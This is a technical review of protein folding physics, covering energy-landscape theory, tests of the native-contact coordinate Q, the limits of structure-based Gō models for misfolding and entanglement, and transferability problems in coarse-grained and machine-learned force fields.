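Now add a folded structure with energy E_N and negligible entropy. The free energy of the misfolded conformations is Ē − ΔE²/(2kT) − TS₀. At the folding temperature Tf, the folded and misfolded states are equally probable, so their free energies must be equal. This gives the energy gap between the folded structure and the average misfolded one:

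Ē − E_N = ΔE²/(2kTf) + Tf·S₀

For example, let S₀ = 36k and Tf = 1.6Tg. This entropy corresponds to about 4 × 10¹⁵ conformations, or 1.8 per residue for a chain of 60 residues. Onuchic and colleagues estimate about 1.5 per residue for compact chains. Then ΔE = √72 kTg ≈ 8.5 kTg. The two terms of the gap are 22.5 kTg and 57.6 kTg, which total about 80 kTg. The lowest state of a random sequence with the same ΔE lies about 72 kTg below the mean.

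So the folded structure of this protein lies only 11% deeper than the best structure a random sequence would find by chance. Dividing one gap by the other shows that the ratio depends only on the two temperatures:

gap / depth of lowest random state = ½ (Tf/Tg + Tg/Tf)

For a typical random sequence the ratio is 1, so Tf equals Tg, and the sequence's best structure becomes stable only at the temperature where the chain stops moving freely. The extra 8 kTg makes the folded structure stable at a temperature where the chain can still move freely. In this model, roughly one random sequence in 100,000 would have a state this deep by chance.

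### From low frustration to one variable

The same numbers suggest why a single variable might work. At Tf, the entropy of the occupied misfolded conformations is still 21.9k, which corresponds to about three billion conformations. If a chain passes through many of them before it folds, their effect on it is close to an average, which depends mainly on how much native structure has formed. Near Tg, only a few conformations are left, each a separate trap, and the folding time depends on which one the chain falls into.

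Wolynes, Onuchic and Thirumalai (1995) concluded that a few parameters should be enough to describe a folding funnel statistically. Onuchic and colleagues add that early folding follows many routes, and distinct pathways appear only late, when few conformations remain.

This argument makes a simple description plausible but does not prove that it works. Billions of occupied conformations may still belong to separate groups with barriers between them. The random energy model omits these barriers because it does not include which conformations can turn into which. Even in Allen and colleagues' λ-repressor model, which has almost no energetic frustration, Q fails to distinguish some states and routes. Only simulations can show how well Q works for a particular protein.

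### Testing Q in atomistic simulations

Simulations suitable for testing the theory became available in 2011, when Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues folded 12 small proteins in explicit water on the special-purpose computer Anton. *Folding of Fourteen Small Proteins with a Residue Specific Force Field* (2014) calls this a remarkable achievement. The test is fair because the simulations' force field applies to any protein and does not favor contacts just because they are native.

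Best, Hummer and Eaton (2013), in *Native contacts determine protein folding mechanisms in atomistic simulations*, used these and related trajectories to test Q for nine proteins of 20 to 80 residues that fold in microseconds to milliseconds. For each value of Q, they calculated the probability that a protein with that value is on a transition path. For diffusive motion, this probability peaks at 1/2 if the coordinate is perfect.

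All nine proteins had a sharp peak near 1/2. For a variant of protein G, the peak was about 0.45, at Q = 0.67. A simplified model of protein G that rewards only native contacts gave 0.46, so Q worked about as well in the realistic simulation as in a model built to suit it. By Peters's formula, a peak of 0.45 means that the committors at that value of Q have a standard deviation of at most 0.16, close to Peters's limit of 0.15, which is a good but imperfect result for such a simple variable. For some proteins the estimated peak was above 1/2, because the trajectories contained few transition paths and the statistical errors were large.

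The choice of proteins may make Q look somewhat better than it is. Best and colleagues included only proteins that have at least 20 residues and show a free-energy barrier along Q. A poor coordinate can hide a barrier, so requiring a barrier along Q could have excluded some proteins for which Q fails.

Particular nonnative contacts could still matter even if Q works well, so Best and colleagues tested them separately. If a contact helps to guide folding, it should last longer on transition paths than in the unfolded state, or the protein should be more likely to be on a transition path when the contact is present. Many native contacts passed these tests. Nonnative contacts lasted about equally long in both, apart from some that were close to native contacts in the sequence. The same exceptions appeared in the simplified model, where nonnative contacts only repel, so geometry alone can explain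 them.

Native contacts also differed in importance, although Q counts them all equally. One hairpin in the protein G variant is largely formed before folding starts, so its contacts are of little use for predicting whether the protein is about to fold.

### Where Q does poorly

The clearest exception among the nine proteins was the designed protein α3D. Its helices often pack against each other in shifted positions as it folds, probably because the sequence of each helix repeats. Nonnative contacts are therefore part of its folding mechanism. Q still had a peak near 1/2 for α3D and located the transition states, but it did not show how the helices got there. Best and colleagues saw a similar but weaker pattern in λ-repressor.

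Q is often a poor coordinate for chains on a grid. Best and colleagues suspect that the limited moves in such models cause this, since a chain can have most of its native contacts and still need many moves to finish folding. They had not tested this explanation.

The folding of very short chains can also be hard to describe simply. Thukral, Daidone and Smith (2011), in *Structured Pathway across the Transition State for Peptide Folding*, simulated a 15-residue hairpin six times, for a total of 15 microseconds. Before the peptide reached its transition state, a bulky tryptophan side chain locked the turn in place through contacts absent from the folded structure, which the peptide then had to break to finish folding. In one run, the peptide folded with the wrong turn but still met the definition of the folded state, which relied on Q and a second measure of native structure. Thukral and colleagues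 noticed the error and removed that transition from their analysis.

Even where Q identifies the transition state, it may not capture slow changes elsewhere. Voelz, Jäger and colleagues (2012) note that proteins often appear to have two or three states in experiments, while network models built from simulations suggest many metastable states and pathways. Q averages over these states, which may be one reason for its long memory.

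### A property of evolved sequences

Simple folding is a property of evolved protein sequences that random chains generally lack. Bryngelson and colleagues cite experiments in which random and designed sequences usually folded into several structures rather than one.

Having a single best structure probably doesn't make natural proteins unusual. In *Implications of thermodynamics of protein folding for evolution of primary sequences*, Shakhnovich and Gutin (1990) used spin-glass methods to suggest that a significant proportion of all sequences could have a dominant fold at low enough temperatures. This fits the random energy model, in which a few conformations dominate any chain below Tg. But a random chain usually lacks a structure that is stable while the chain can still move freely enough to find it.

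Designed proteins like α3D help separate stability from low frustration, because their designers selected for a stable structure but not for a smooth folding path to it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the protein G variant was also designed and showed no such problem. However, that variant was based on a natural protein, so it may have kept much of the smoothness that evolution produced.

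Evolution sometimes favors more than one funnel. *The Energy Landscape Perspective* explains that many biological molecules have several functions that require different structures, and that their landscapes often have a funnel for each structure. Similarity to just one of these structures therefore describes the whole landscape poorly.

### Does the funnel explain too much?

Karplus (1997) remarked that pessimism about whether proteins could fold at all had given way to optimism that they obviously should. This shift is a reason to be suspicious of the funnel explanation, because if "funneled" means only that a protein folds quickly and reliably, calling its energy landscape funneled does not explain why it does.

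The drawing can also mislead, because its narrowing walls seem to steer the protein toward the bottom. The width represents the chain's entropy, and Karplus (2011), in *Behind the folding funnel diagram*, points out that losing entropy hinders folding instead of guiding it. Only the downward slope drives the chain toward its folded structure. In the example above, entropy contributes 57.6 kTg to the gap that the energy has to overcome.

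A steep funnel is only one possible solution to Levinthal's problem. *Buffed energy landscapes* (Plotkin and Wolynes, 2003) describes sequences with only a weak overall slope but unusually low barriers between traps. These sequences could also fold quickly, although Plotkin and Wolynes expect them to be much rarer than funneled ones. The claim that a protein has a steep funnel could therefore be false even if the protein folds well.

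The theory also predicts that proteins fold at a higher temperature than the one at which their misfolded forms freeze into a glassy state. Onuchic and colleagues cite heat measurements on legumin, a seed protein. The native protein unfolded at about 410 kelvin, and the denatured material turned glassy at about 320, a ratio of 1.3. They expect a single chain to freeze at a lower temperature than the clumped material did, which would make its ratio higher. The evidence is encouraging but indirect, because nobody measured the glass temperature of a single misfolded chain.

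Evolution should also have left evidence in protein sequences. A Rice University study, reported by R&D World, estimated a "selection temperature" for several protein families. This temperature is low if evolution has strongly favored sequences with a low energy in the folded structure. It was below the folding temperature for every protein tested, as the theory requires. *Fuzziness and Frustration in the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* reports that random mutation and selection experiments also quantitatively fit a strongly funneled landscape.

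The contact tests by Best and colleagues are the most direct evidence about mechanism, because they could easily have shown that nonnative contacts matter in most of the nine proteins. One objection is that many of these proteins fold unusually fast and may have less frustration than most. Best and colleagues reply that the simulated chains were almost as compact when unfolded as when folded, usually within about 10% in radius, so they had plenty of chances to form nonnative contacts. But this does not show that nonnative contacts would matter as little in slower proteins. Testing that would take equally long simulations, relative to the folding time, of larger and slower proteins.

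## Models built from the folded structure and their blindness to misfolding

If native contacts guide folding and other contacts hardly matter, a researcher can try leaving the others out of the model. Ueda, Taketomi and Gō did this in 1975, and researchers now call such models Gō models, or structure-based models. The simplified λ-repressor that Allen and colleagues studied is one example. A Gō model needs the folded structure as its input, so it can't predict that structure, but it can show how the chain might reach it. It takes so little computation that researchers can simulate a protein folding hundreds of times. However, its energy function rules out some kinds of misfolding before the simulation starts.

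### The energy function, term by term

Clementi, Nymeyer and Onuchic (2000), in *Topological and energetic factors*, used a version that became popular. Each residue is one bead, placed at its central carbon atom. Up to the sign convention for the angles, the energy is

E = Σ K_r(r − r₀)² + Σ K_θ(θ − θ₀)² + Σ K_φ,n [1 − cos n(φ − φ₀)]
  + Σ_native ε[5(σ/r)¹² − 6(σ/r)¹⁰] + Σ_other ε₂(4 Å/r)¹²

The first three sums hold the chain together and set its local shape. They depend on the distance r between neighboring beads, the angle θ formed by three beads in a row, and the dihedral angle φ formed by four. The subscript 0 marks the value in the folded structure. The constants are 100ε for the first sum, 20ε for the second, and ε (n = 1) and 0.5ε (n = 3) for the third, so the chain twists much more easily than it stretches.

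The fourth sum covers the native contacts between residues at least four places apart in the chain. A pair's energy is −ε at σ, its distance in the folded structure, −0.41ε at 1.2σ and −0.07ε at 1.5σ. Every native contact has the same strength, whichever amino acids form it.

The last sum covers all other pairs. Their energy always falls as the two beads move apart, so the beads only repel each other. The folded structure minimizes each of the first four sums at once, which is the extreme case of minimal frustration.

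### What the folded structure determines

Experimenters study a protein's transition state by changing one residue and comparing two effects:

Φ = change in the folding barrier / change in the stability of the folded state

A Φ near 1 suggests that the residue's contacts have formed at the transition state, and a Φ near 0 suggests that they have not. For example, if a mutation reduces the protein's stability by 2 kilocalories per mole and Φ is 0.5, the barrier rises by 1 kilocalorie per mole and folding slows about fivefold at room temperature.

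Clementi and colleagues calculated Φ for models of five proteins with 57 to 155 residues by deleting one native contact at a time. In chymotrypsin inhibitor 2, Φ was generally above 0.6 within the helix and in a small core around the third and fourth strands. It was nearly always below 0.2 for contacts between the helix and the first, second, fifth and sixth strands. Mutation experiments also show that the first, fifth and sixth strands are unstructured at the transition state. Three of the five proteins fold through an intermediate state, and so did their models. The models failed most clearly on the first helix of barnase, which packs early in experiments but late in the model.

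These results concern the routes proteins take as they fold, not how fast they fold. Clementi and colleagues did not simulate folding kinetics and did not expect the barrier heights to be right. They do cite a finding by Plaxco and coworkers that the folding rates of small proteins correlate with how far apart contacting residues are along the chain, which suggests that the folded structure also influences relative rates. But absolute rates can be far off. In the one-bead model from Nissley, Jiang and colleagues (2022), *Universal protein misfolding intermediates can bypass the proteostasis network and remain soluble*, proteins fold about four million times faster than they do in reality.

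The folded structure does not always determine the folding route either. Two SH3 domains that share only about 30% of their sequence have highly correlated Φ values, which supports the Gō approach. But proteins L and G share a fold, and protein L begins folding with its first hairpin while protein G begins with its second. *Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence* (2026) uses this pair as a stringent test. A Gō model that makes all native contacts equally strong can predict both routes correctly only from small differences between the two folded structures.

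### Why a longer simulation does not help

Suppose two parts of a real protein stick together through ten non-native contacts, each of which lowers the energy by kT. Together the contacts make this misfolded configuration e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more probable than it would be without them. In the Gō model, the same ten contacts raise the energy, so the model underestimates the configuration's probability by at least that factor. Moving the two parts apart in the model lowers the energy and usually gives the chain more freedom, so non-native contacts cannot make a misfolded state stable there, however long the simulation runs.

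A hidden barrier causes a sampling error that a long enough simulation would correct, but a longer simulation of a Gō model converges more precisely on the wrong populations. Forward and reverse runs can agree, and so can runs from different starting structures, because these checks only test whether the simulation has properly sampled the model's energy function. A researcher who knew the missing energies could reweight the configurations, but the important ones would be 22,000 times too rare in the sample.

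Models built from the folded structure can still produce some misfolded states. In their model of the protein CheY, Clementi and colleagues found a trap in which all five helices had formed. The trap contains only native contacts, but they formed in an order that blocks further folding. The protein had to unfold partly before it could finish folding, because the last two helices are unstructured at the transition state. Experiments had already suggested such a misfolded state.

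### Domain swapping

Many large proteins contain several similar domains in a row. Neighboring domains can swap segments, so that a segment of one completes the fold of the other. An ordinary Gō model excludes this because the swapped segments don't touch in the correctly folded protein.

In *Structural Determinants of Misfolding in Multidomain Proteins*, Tian and Best (2016) removed this restriction with one rule. If residues i and j attract each other within a domain of length L, then residue i also attracts residue j + L, the copy of j in the next domain, and residue i + L attracts j. All these attractions have the same strength. They ran 1,024 simulations of a pair of identical domains for each of seven proteins. The table compares the results for four of these proteins with experiments, some of which used longer chains of domains.

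| Domain | Misfolded in simulation | Misfolded in experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Titin I27 | about 8% | about 2% when stretched, 5–6% by fluorescence |
| Tenascin TNfn3 | about 11% | about 4% in natural tenascin |
| Protein G | none | below 0.2% |
| Ubiquitin | none | no complete swaps detected |

The percentages agree only roughly, but the model separates the domains that swap from those that don't. Protein G and ubiquitin never misfolded in 1,024 runs, so their simulated rate is probably below 0.3%. Tian and Best traced the difference to the swapped domain that forms first, in the middle of the chain. This domain was unstable on its own for protein G and ubiquitin, but stable for nearly all the swaps they examined in the other five proteins.

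The experimental evidence is strong but indirect. *Tandem domain swapping* (Lafita, Tian and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments in which researchers pull a chain of titin domains from both ends. Each domain normally unfolds separately and lengthens the chain by a fixed amount, but occasionally the chain lengthens by twice that amount at once, as if two domains had folded into one unit. In other experiments, fluorescent labels on two neighboring domains were as close together as labels at the same positions within a single domain. Nobody had yet solved the structure of such a swap.

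The fluorescence experiments also revealed a state that the swapping rule cannot produce. It lasted only seconds, and researchers attributed it to matching segments of two domains lying side by side, as in amyloid fibrils. In that arrangement, residue i is next to its own copy, i + L, a pairing that corresponds to no native contact. According to Lafita and colleagues, simulations that added a sequence-based energy to the Gō model predicted such a state.

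### Chains threaded through the wrong loop

Edward O'Brien's group at Pennsylvania State University uses Gō models to study a subtler kind of misfolding. When two residues far apart along the chain touch, the chain between them forms a loop, and another part of the chain may pass through it. About 70% of the globular proteins in the bacterium *E. coli* have such an entanglement in their folded structure. A protein can misfold by failing to thread a loop that should be threaded, or by threading one that should be empty. A Gō model can represent both errors because most native contacts can still form around them. The beads repel each other and the bonds hardly stretch, so the chain can't pass through itself and usually has to unfold correctly folded parts to fix the error.

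Nissley and colleagues simulated 122 *E. coli* proteins emerging from the ribosome, 50 times each. 27% of the runs ended in misfolded structures, and 82% of those structures had a changed entanglement. The proteins' estimated folding times ranged from 0.04 seconds to 10²² days. The longest estimates are extrapolations, and show only that misfolded proteins in the model have great difficulty escaping their misfolded state.

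The traps might be an artifact of using one bead per residue and favoring the folded structure. To test this, Vu, Sitarik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-native entanglement protein misfolding observed in all-atom simulations*, looked for them in atomistic simulations whose energy function has no built-in preference for native contacts. Wrongly entangled states appeared as ubiquitin and λ-repressor folded. At body temperature they lasted about 2 microseconds on average in ubiquitin and 0.4 microseconds in λ-repressor. These states therefore also occur in the more detailed model, but they are not long-lived traps in proteins this small.

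For IspE, an enzyme with 283 residues, Vu and colleagues estimated that some misfolded structures last for days to months, compared with 3 hours for the folded state. They extrapolated these lifetimes from simulations at 600 to 800 kelvin and caution that the estimates support only qualitative conclusions. They also unfolded the real enzyme chemically, let it refold for an hour, and compared it with enzyme that had never been unfolded. Using a protein-cutting enzyme and a chemical that links nearby residues, they found 33 differences. Five groups of misfolded structures from the Gō model together accounted for 29 of them, and the best single group accounted for 22. This is good evidence that IspE stays misfolded for a long time, but weaker evidence for entanglement, because both techniques detect changes in exposure or distance whatever their cause, and five varied groups have many chances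 to match.

Results from tests on many proteins are harder to explain by flexible matching. *A widespread protein misfolding mechanism is differentially rescued by chaperones* (Sitarik, Vu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed cutting experiments on 345 refolded *E. coli* proteins. After correction for length and amino acid composition, the odds of a structural change were about three times as high for proteins with a native entanglement (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.0). Within these proteins, changes were also more common in the entangled regions.

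Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Protein entanglement misfolding influences whether proteins undergo proteasomal degradation*, looked for an effect in human cells, which mark many faulty proteins for destruction with a small protein tag. Among 1,490 proteins, the cells had tagged 38% of those with native entanglements within six hours of making them, compared with 20% of the others. After correcting for protein length, the odds of being tagged were 1.93 times higher for proteins with native entanglements. Two of three other data sets also showed a significant association.

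Their Gō simulations explain only part of this pattern. Tagged proteins with entanglements misfolded with an average probability of 0.35, versus 0.08 for untagged proteins without them. But untagged proteins with entanglements misfolded almost as often as the tagged ones, at 0.29. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these proteins avoid tagging because their misfolded forms look more like the folded protein, with 93% of the normal number of native contacts, compared with 80% for the tagged proteins. This difference tended to shrink in longer simulations. The researchers acknowledge that their study does not establish that entanglement causes tagging.

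Refolding experiments may exaggerate how much misfolding occurs in cells. According to *Chaperone dependency during biogenesis does not correlate with chaperone dependency during refolding*, the enzyme phosphoglycerate kinase cannot refold after chemical unfolding, even with help from chaperones, the proteins that assist folding. But the paper's experiments suggest that the enzyme folds efficiently in cells as the ribosome makes it, even when major chaperones are missing. Most of the direct structural evidence for entangled misfolding comes from refolded proteins, and nobody has published a high-resolution structure of any of the predicted states.

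### Misfolding that the models exclude

Gō models can therefore represent native contacts that form in the wrong order, between the wrong copies of a domain, or around a wrongly threaded loop. They exclude states that depend on attraction between residues that don't touch in the folded structure, such as strands paired out of register or the shifted helices that Best and colleagues saw in α3D.

A common defense of these models is that non-native contacts mostly act as friction. *Discrete Kinetic Models from Funneled Energy Landscape Simulations* takes this view but names the protein Im7 as an exception. *Intermediates* describes a direct test on apomyoglobin, in which researchers shortened side chains that touch nothing in the folded protein. This destabilized an early folding intermediate, so those side chains must have helped hold it together.

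Aggregation is the most important process these models leave out. Proteins often clump because sticky residues that are normally buried become exposed and attach to other molecules. In an ordinary Gō model of several chains, the chains only repel each other, so they won't clump at any concentration. The swapping rule would let identical chains exchange parts, but it wouldn't make sticky surfaces attract. Nissley and colleagues predict that many misfolded proteins stay soluble, but they base this on a separate calculation of how much aggregation-prone surface each simulated structure exposes.

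That prediction may also be too optimistic. In 58% of the misfolded runs, the number of native contacts was within 10% of normal, which is one reason the structures seem likely to escape chaperones and stay soluble. But a Gō model can stabilize a misfolded state only with native contacts, so it favors misfolded states that resemble the folded one. Real proteins may also get trapped in states that resemble it less, which the simulations could not produce.

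### Repairs and their cost

The most direct fix is to add some non-native attraction. *Energetic Frustrations in Protein Folding at Residue Resolution* does this for the protein Im9 by letting hydrophobic (oily) residues attract each other even if they don't touch in the folded structure. *Nonnative Energetic Frustrations in Protein Folding at Residual Level* extends the approach to a family of proteins made of strands.

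The folded structure does not determine the strength of this attraction, so the researcher has to choose it or fit it to other data, and the model's results then depend on the value used. Too little attraction leaves the misfolded states unstable, and too much destroys the funnel. In the random energy model example from the previous section, the folded structure was only 11% deeper than the best misfolded one. If the average gap stayed the same, increasing the spread of misfolded energies by 11% would make the two equally deep. A pure Gō model starts with much less roughness, so it can tolerate a larger increase.

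An atomistic energy function allows any pair of residues to attract each other, but it takes much more computation. Vu and colleagues analyzed 8 milliseconds of simulations of ubiquitin, a protein of 76 residues. Folding IspE this way was infeasible, so they took its misfolded structures from a Gō model and added the atoms afterward. They could use their atomistic calculation to test how long those structures would last, but not to find misfolded states that the Gō model had excluded.

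## Why coarse-grained force fields fail outside their conditions

A Gō model takes its energy function from the protein's folded structure. Researchers can instead derive a coarse-grained force field from atomistic simulations, without specifying how the protein folds. A coarse-grained force field is an energy function for a model in which each particle, or bead, stands for several atoms. Such a model can in principle give every arrangement of its beads the same probability as the atomistic simulation does, but it often fails at temperatures or densities other than those researchers fitted it to, and some of its predictions can be wrong even under the fitted conditions.

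### The exact effective energy

A coarse-graining map M turns atomic positions r into bead positions R = M(r). It may put each bead at the center of mass of a group of atoms, or keep a few atoms and drop the rest. A common map for proteins keeps only the central carbon of each residue, so the side chains and all the water disappear.

Many atomic configurations share the same R. If U(r) is the atomic energy, the exact effective energy of the beads is, apart from a constant,

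W(R) = −kT ln ∫ e^(−U(r)/kT) δ(M(r) − R) dr

The δ restricts the integral to configurations that map to R. W is therefore a free-energy surface with all the bead positions as its collective variables. Venturin and Clementi (2026), in *Temperature transferable Machine Learned Coarse Grained model for proteins*, split it into two parts:

W(R) = E(R) − T·S(R)

E(R) is the average energy of the atomic configurations that map to R, and S(R) is their entropy. W therefore changes with temperature even though U does not. Suppose a compact arrangement of beads has an average energy 6 kilocalories per mole lower than an extended one, but the extended one allows 10,000 times as many atomic configurations. At 300 kelvin, the extra entropy lowers the extended arrangement's W by 5.5 kilocalories per mole, so the compact arrangement's W is still lower by 0.5. At 350 kelvin, the extra entropy lowers it by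 6.4, so the extended arrangement's W is lower by 0.4. A model that uses the 300-kelvin W at 350 kelvin will favor the wrong arrangement.

The omitted particles also make W depend on density and on many beads at once. *Beware of density dependent pair potentials* (Louis, 2002) explains this with large hard spheres surrounded by small ones, where the map keeps only the large spheres. Each large sphere has a zone around it that the centers of the small spheres cannot enter. When two large spheres come close enough, their zones overlap, which leaves more room for the small spheres and lowers W. In the coarse-grained model, this looks like an attraction between the large spheres.

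If three zones overlap in the same place, adding up the pairs miscounts the shared volume, so W needs a three-body term. W is exactly a sum over pairs only if the small spheres' radius is less than about 15% of the large spheres' radius. The attraction also depends on the density of the small spheres. In a closed container, if the zones fill 20% of the volume, the small spheres are confined to the other 80%, and the attraction is about 25% stronger than if the zones filled almost none of it.

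### Transferability and representability

Johnson, Head-Gordon and Louis (2007), in *Representability problems for coarse-grained water potentials*, distinguish two failures. One is the transferability problem, in which a model fitted under one condition gives wrong results under another, as in the example with two temperatures. *Non-conformal coarse-grained potentials for water* (2017) reports a drastic case in which two potentials made a slab of liquid water evaporate completely.

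A representability problem occurs when no single model of a given type can reproduce two properties at once, even under the condition used for fitting. Refitting at every temperature and density solves the transferability problem but not this one.

### The wrong pressure from the right structure

Louis shows how a representability problem arises when a potential between pairs of particles has to stand in for three-body interactions. The simplest case is a dense fluid of soft particles spread almost evenly through space at density ρ. Let a be the pair interaction added up over all separations, and b the three-body interaction added up over all positions of the other two particles, both in units of kT. The interactions then contribute aρ²/2 + bρ³/6 to the free energy per unit volume, and the true pressure is

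P/kT = ρ + aρ²/2 + bρ³/3

A pair potential can replace both interactions and reproduce the fluid's pair structure, g(r), which measures how often two particles are a distance r apart. This structure depends on the second derivative of the free energy with respect to density. The interaction term contributes a + bρ to that derivative, so the total strength of the pair potential must be a + bρ, which depends on density.

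The usual pressure formula, called the virial equation, adds up the force between each pair multiplied by their separation. For a pair potential of total strength v, it gives ρ + vρ²/2. Inserting v = a + bρ gives

P/kT = ρ + aρ²/2 + bρ³/2

The usual pressure formula makes the three-body term 50% too large. A standard correction for how the potential changes with volume makes the error worse by increasing this term to bρ³, three times its true value. In Louis's example, the potential is (1 + 0.1ρ)·e^(−r²), in units of kT. At ρ = 10, the true pressure is about 47 times that of an ideal gas, but the usual formula gives 57 and the formula with the correction gives 85.

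The compressibility route does give the right pressure. The compressibility measures how easily the density changes, and it can be calculated from g(r) whatever the interactions are. Integrating over density, starting from zero, then gives the pressure, but this requires a new potential at every density along the way.

Matching the energy instead of the structure gives a different potential, with strength a + bρ/3. Its density-dependent part is a third as large, so no single pair potential reproduces both the structure and the energy.

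The error is sometimes less serious. Louis and coworkers replaced whole polymer coils with single soft particles and fitted a potential to their structure at each density. The usual formula overestimated the pressure by about 15% in concentrated solutions and by much less in dilute ones. Leaving out the many-body effects altogether was worse, because the pressure then grew with density at the wrong rate.

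Louis suggests letting the potential depend on the local density around each particle, which is a more natural way to include many-body effects. *Progress toward a better BOCS* (2026) develops such potentials and fits them to atomistic forces.

### Water as a single bead

Johnson and colleagues expected water to be hard to model with round beads, because water molecules attract one another in particular directions, while a round bead interacts the same way in every direction. They simulated 1,728 molecules of a standard water model at temperatures from 235 to 310 kelvin and a range of densities. At each temperature and density, they adjusted a one-bead potential until it reproduced g(r) for the oxygen atoms.

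This is a strong test because Henderson proved in 1974 that, at a given temperature and density, only one pair potential can produce a given g(r), apart from an added constant. If that potential gives the wrong value for another property, no pair potential can reproduce both.

The beads had the right compressibility, but their pressure and internal energy were wrong. In some regions the pressure fell as the density rose, which is impossible in a stable fluid. Too many groups of three neighbors formed 60-degree angles, as in closely packed spheres. The beads also diffused about ten times too fast.

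Some trends survived coarse-graining. At low temperatures, compression makes water molecules diffuse faster over a certain range of densities, and the beads did the same at nearly the same densities. But this required a separate potential for each density. The effect disappeared when any one of those potentials was used at all densities.

The size of such errors is hard to predict. In *No free lunch for effective potentials* (2010), a conference comment, Louis asked whether anyone could have foreseen that a potential that reproduced the radial distribution function g(r) so well would give such inaccurate energies and pressures.

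### Force matching and relative entropy

Nobody can calculate the integral for W directly for a protein, so researchers fit an approximation. Force matching has three steps:

1. Simulate all the atoms and record their positions and forces.
2. Map the positions to beads and combine the atomic forces into a force on each bead.
3. Adjust the coarse-grained energy to minimize the average squared difference between its forces and the recorded ones.

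The same R can occur with many different forces, depending on where the omitted atoms are. The single prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of these forces, which is exactly the force that W exerts. *Scaling Transferable Coarse-graining with Mean Force Matching* (Park, Chennakesavalu and Rotskoff, 2026) shows that the squared error being minimized is the sum of the model's error and the scatter of the forces around their average. No model can reduce the scatter, so force matching needs a great deal of data to average it out.

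A coarse-grained force field is least accurate on barriers, where an ordinary simulation collects few configurations. These errors affect populations as well as rates, because the relative depth of two valleys depends on the forces along the whole path between them. A constant force error of 0.5 kilocalories per mole per ångström across a barrier 4 ångströms wide shifts the relative depth by 2 kilocalories per mole. At 300 kelvin, that changes the ratio of the populations almost 30-fold.

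Relative-entropy fitting, which Scott Shell proposed in 2008, compares probabilities instead of forces. It minimizes

D = average of ln[ P(R) / P_model(R) ] over the atomistic data

D is zero only if the two distributions match. If λ is an adjustable parameter of the model's energy U_model, then

dD/dλ = (1/kT) · [ average of ∂U_model/∂λ in the atomistic data − the same average in the model ]

The researcher simulates the beads, compares the two averages, adjusts λ, and repeats until they agree. If the pair potential is freely adjustable, this means matching the number of pairs at each distance. The fit then reproduces g(r) and gives the same potential as the water study, with the same wrong pressure.

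With a flexible enough energy function and enough data, both methods give W. With pair potentials alone, they generally give different models, because one minimizes errors in the forces and the other minimizes errors in the distribution.

### A neural network for many proteins

Neural networks can represent energies that depend on many beads at once. In *Navigating protein landscapes with a machine-learned transferable coarse-grained model* (2025), Charron, Bonneau and colleagues used one to build a force field that works for proteins absent from its training data. An earlier paper, *Machine learning coarse-grained potentials of protein thermodynamics*, covered twelve proteins with one model, but trained it on simulations of those same twelve.

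Charron and colleagues represented each residue with five beads (four for glycine) and left out the water. They trained the network by force matching on simulations of 50 small protein domains in their folded states and about 1,200 pairs of very short fragments. They added simple terms for bonds, angles and repulsion to prevent impossible shapes. With those terms alone, the small test proteins stayed unfolded, so any folding came from what the network had learned.

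The test proteins had sequence similarities of at most 40% to the training set. The model correctly made the folded state the most stable for chignolin, Trp-cage and villin. It also reproduced a misfolded state of chignolin from the atomistic simulations. It folded two larger proteins, of 54 and 73 residues, from fully stretched chains. A disordered peptide called PUMA formed a helix next to its natural partner protein but not next to ubiquitin, although the training data contained no protein complexes. For mutations in ubiquitin, the predicted changes in stability had a correlation of 0.63 with experiment and an average error of 1.25 kilocalories per mole.

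The model failed most clearly on BBA, a 28-residue protein with both a helix and strands. It predicted a local free-energy minimum for the folded state but made that state less stable than the unfolded one. It also made disordered proteins too compact and too structured. Charron and colleagues trained the model under a single condition and do not expect it to work at other temperatures or pressures.

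### More data, more temperatures and fewer beads

Park and colleagues reduced the noise in force matching by holding the beads still for 2 to 4 nanoseconds while the other atoms moved, then averaging the forces. A network trained on 2,000 of these averages had a lower test error than one trained on 750,000 instantaneous forces. Their largest data set had 100,000 averages from 1,000 protein domains. The best models reproduced the main states of Trp-cage and gave BBA a folded state, although neither protein was in the training set. The surfaces were still inaccurate near transition states, and the more accurate networks were too slow to offer a dramatic gain over atomistic simulation. Side chains that rearrange slowly could also bias the averages, which is an example of the hidden-barrier problem.

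Venturin and Clementi simulated chignolin at five temperatures and trained one network on the data from 320 and 380 kelvin, building the relation ∂W/∂T = −S into its design. The table compares this network with an ordinary one trained only at 320 kelvin. It lists the stability of the folded state in kilocalories per mole, and positive values mean the folded state is favored.

| Temperature | Atomistic simulation | Trained at 320 K | Trained at 320 and 380 K |
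|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 1.80 ± 0.56 | 2.55 | 2.34 |
| 320 K | 1.59 ± 0.24 | 2.49 | 2.13 |
| 350 K | 1.49 ± 0.48 | 0.70 | 1.56 |
| 380 K | 1.41 ± 0.77 | −0.63 | 0.79 |
| 400 K | 1.02 ± 0.77 | −1.52 | 0.27 |

With the ordinary network, chignolin unfolds at high temperatures where it stays mostly folded in the atomistic simulation. The temperature-dependent network avoids this, though the atomistic values have large errors and chignolin has only ten residues.

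Chignolin may also be too easy a test. Pasos-Trejo, Sagresti and Clementi (2026), in *An Exploration of Physical and Chemical Representation in Coarse-Grained, Machine-Learned Protein Models*, trained separate models for four proteins with seven choices of beads. A chignolin model visited all the right states even when every bead was identical and so carried no information about the amino acid sequence. The same simplification failed completely for BBA. Even with five types of bead, a BBA model made an intermediate more stable than the folded state.

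Using more beads per residue did not reliably improve the models. For three of the four proteins, at least one model with a single bead per residue matched the atomistic surface better than both five-bead models. Pasos-Trejo and colleagues suspect this is because the network has fewer possible interactions to learn when there are fewer beads, but they caution that models of single proteins may not show whether the same is true of transferable models.

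### Giving each property its own formula

One defense of coarse-grained models is that some of these errors come from using the wrong formula, not the wrong model. W is a free energy, so treating it as an ordinary potential energy gives the wrong internal energy even if W is exact. Instead, each property A needs its own mapped version:

A(R) = average of A(r) over the atomic configurations that map to R

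Averaging A(R) over the beads' equilibrium distribution then gives exactly the atomistic result. The mapped energy is E(R) = W − T·∂W/∂T, and the pressure needs a corresponding term for how W changes with volume. Louis quotes a similar, much older warning that density-dependent pair potentials are "mathematical constructs to be used in specified equations rather than physical quantities."

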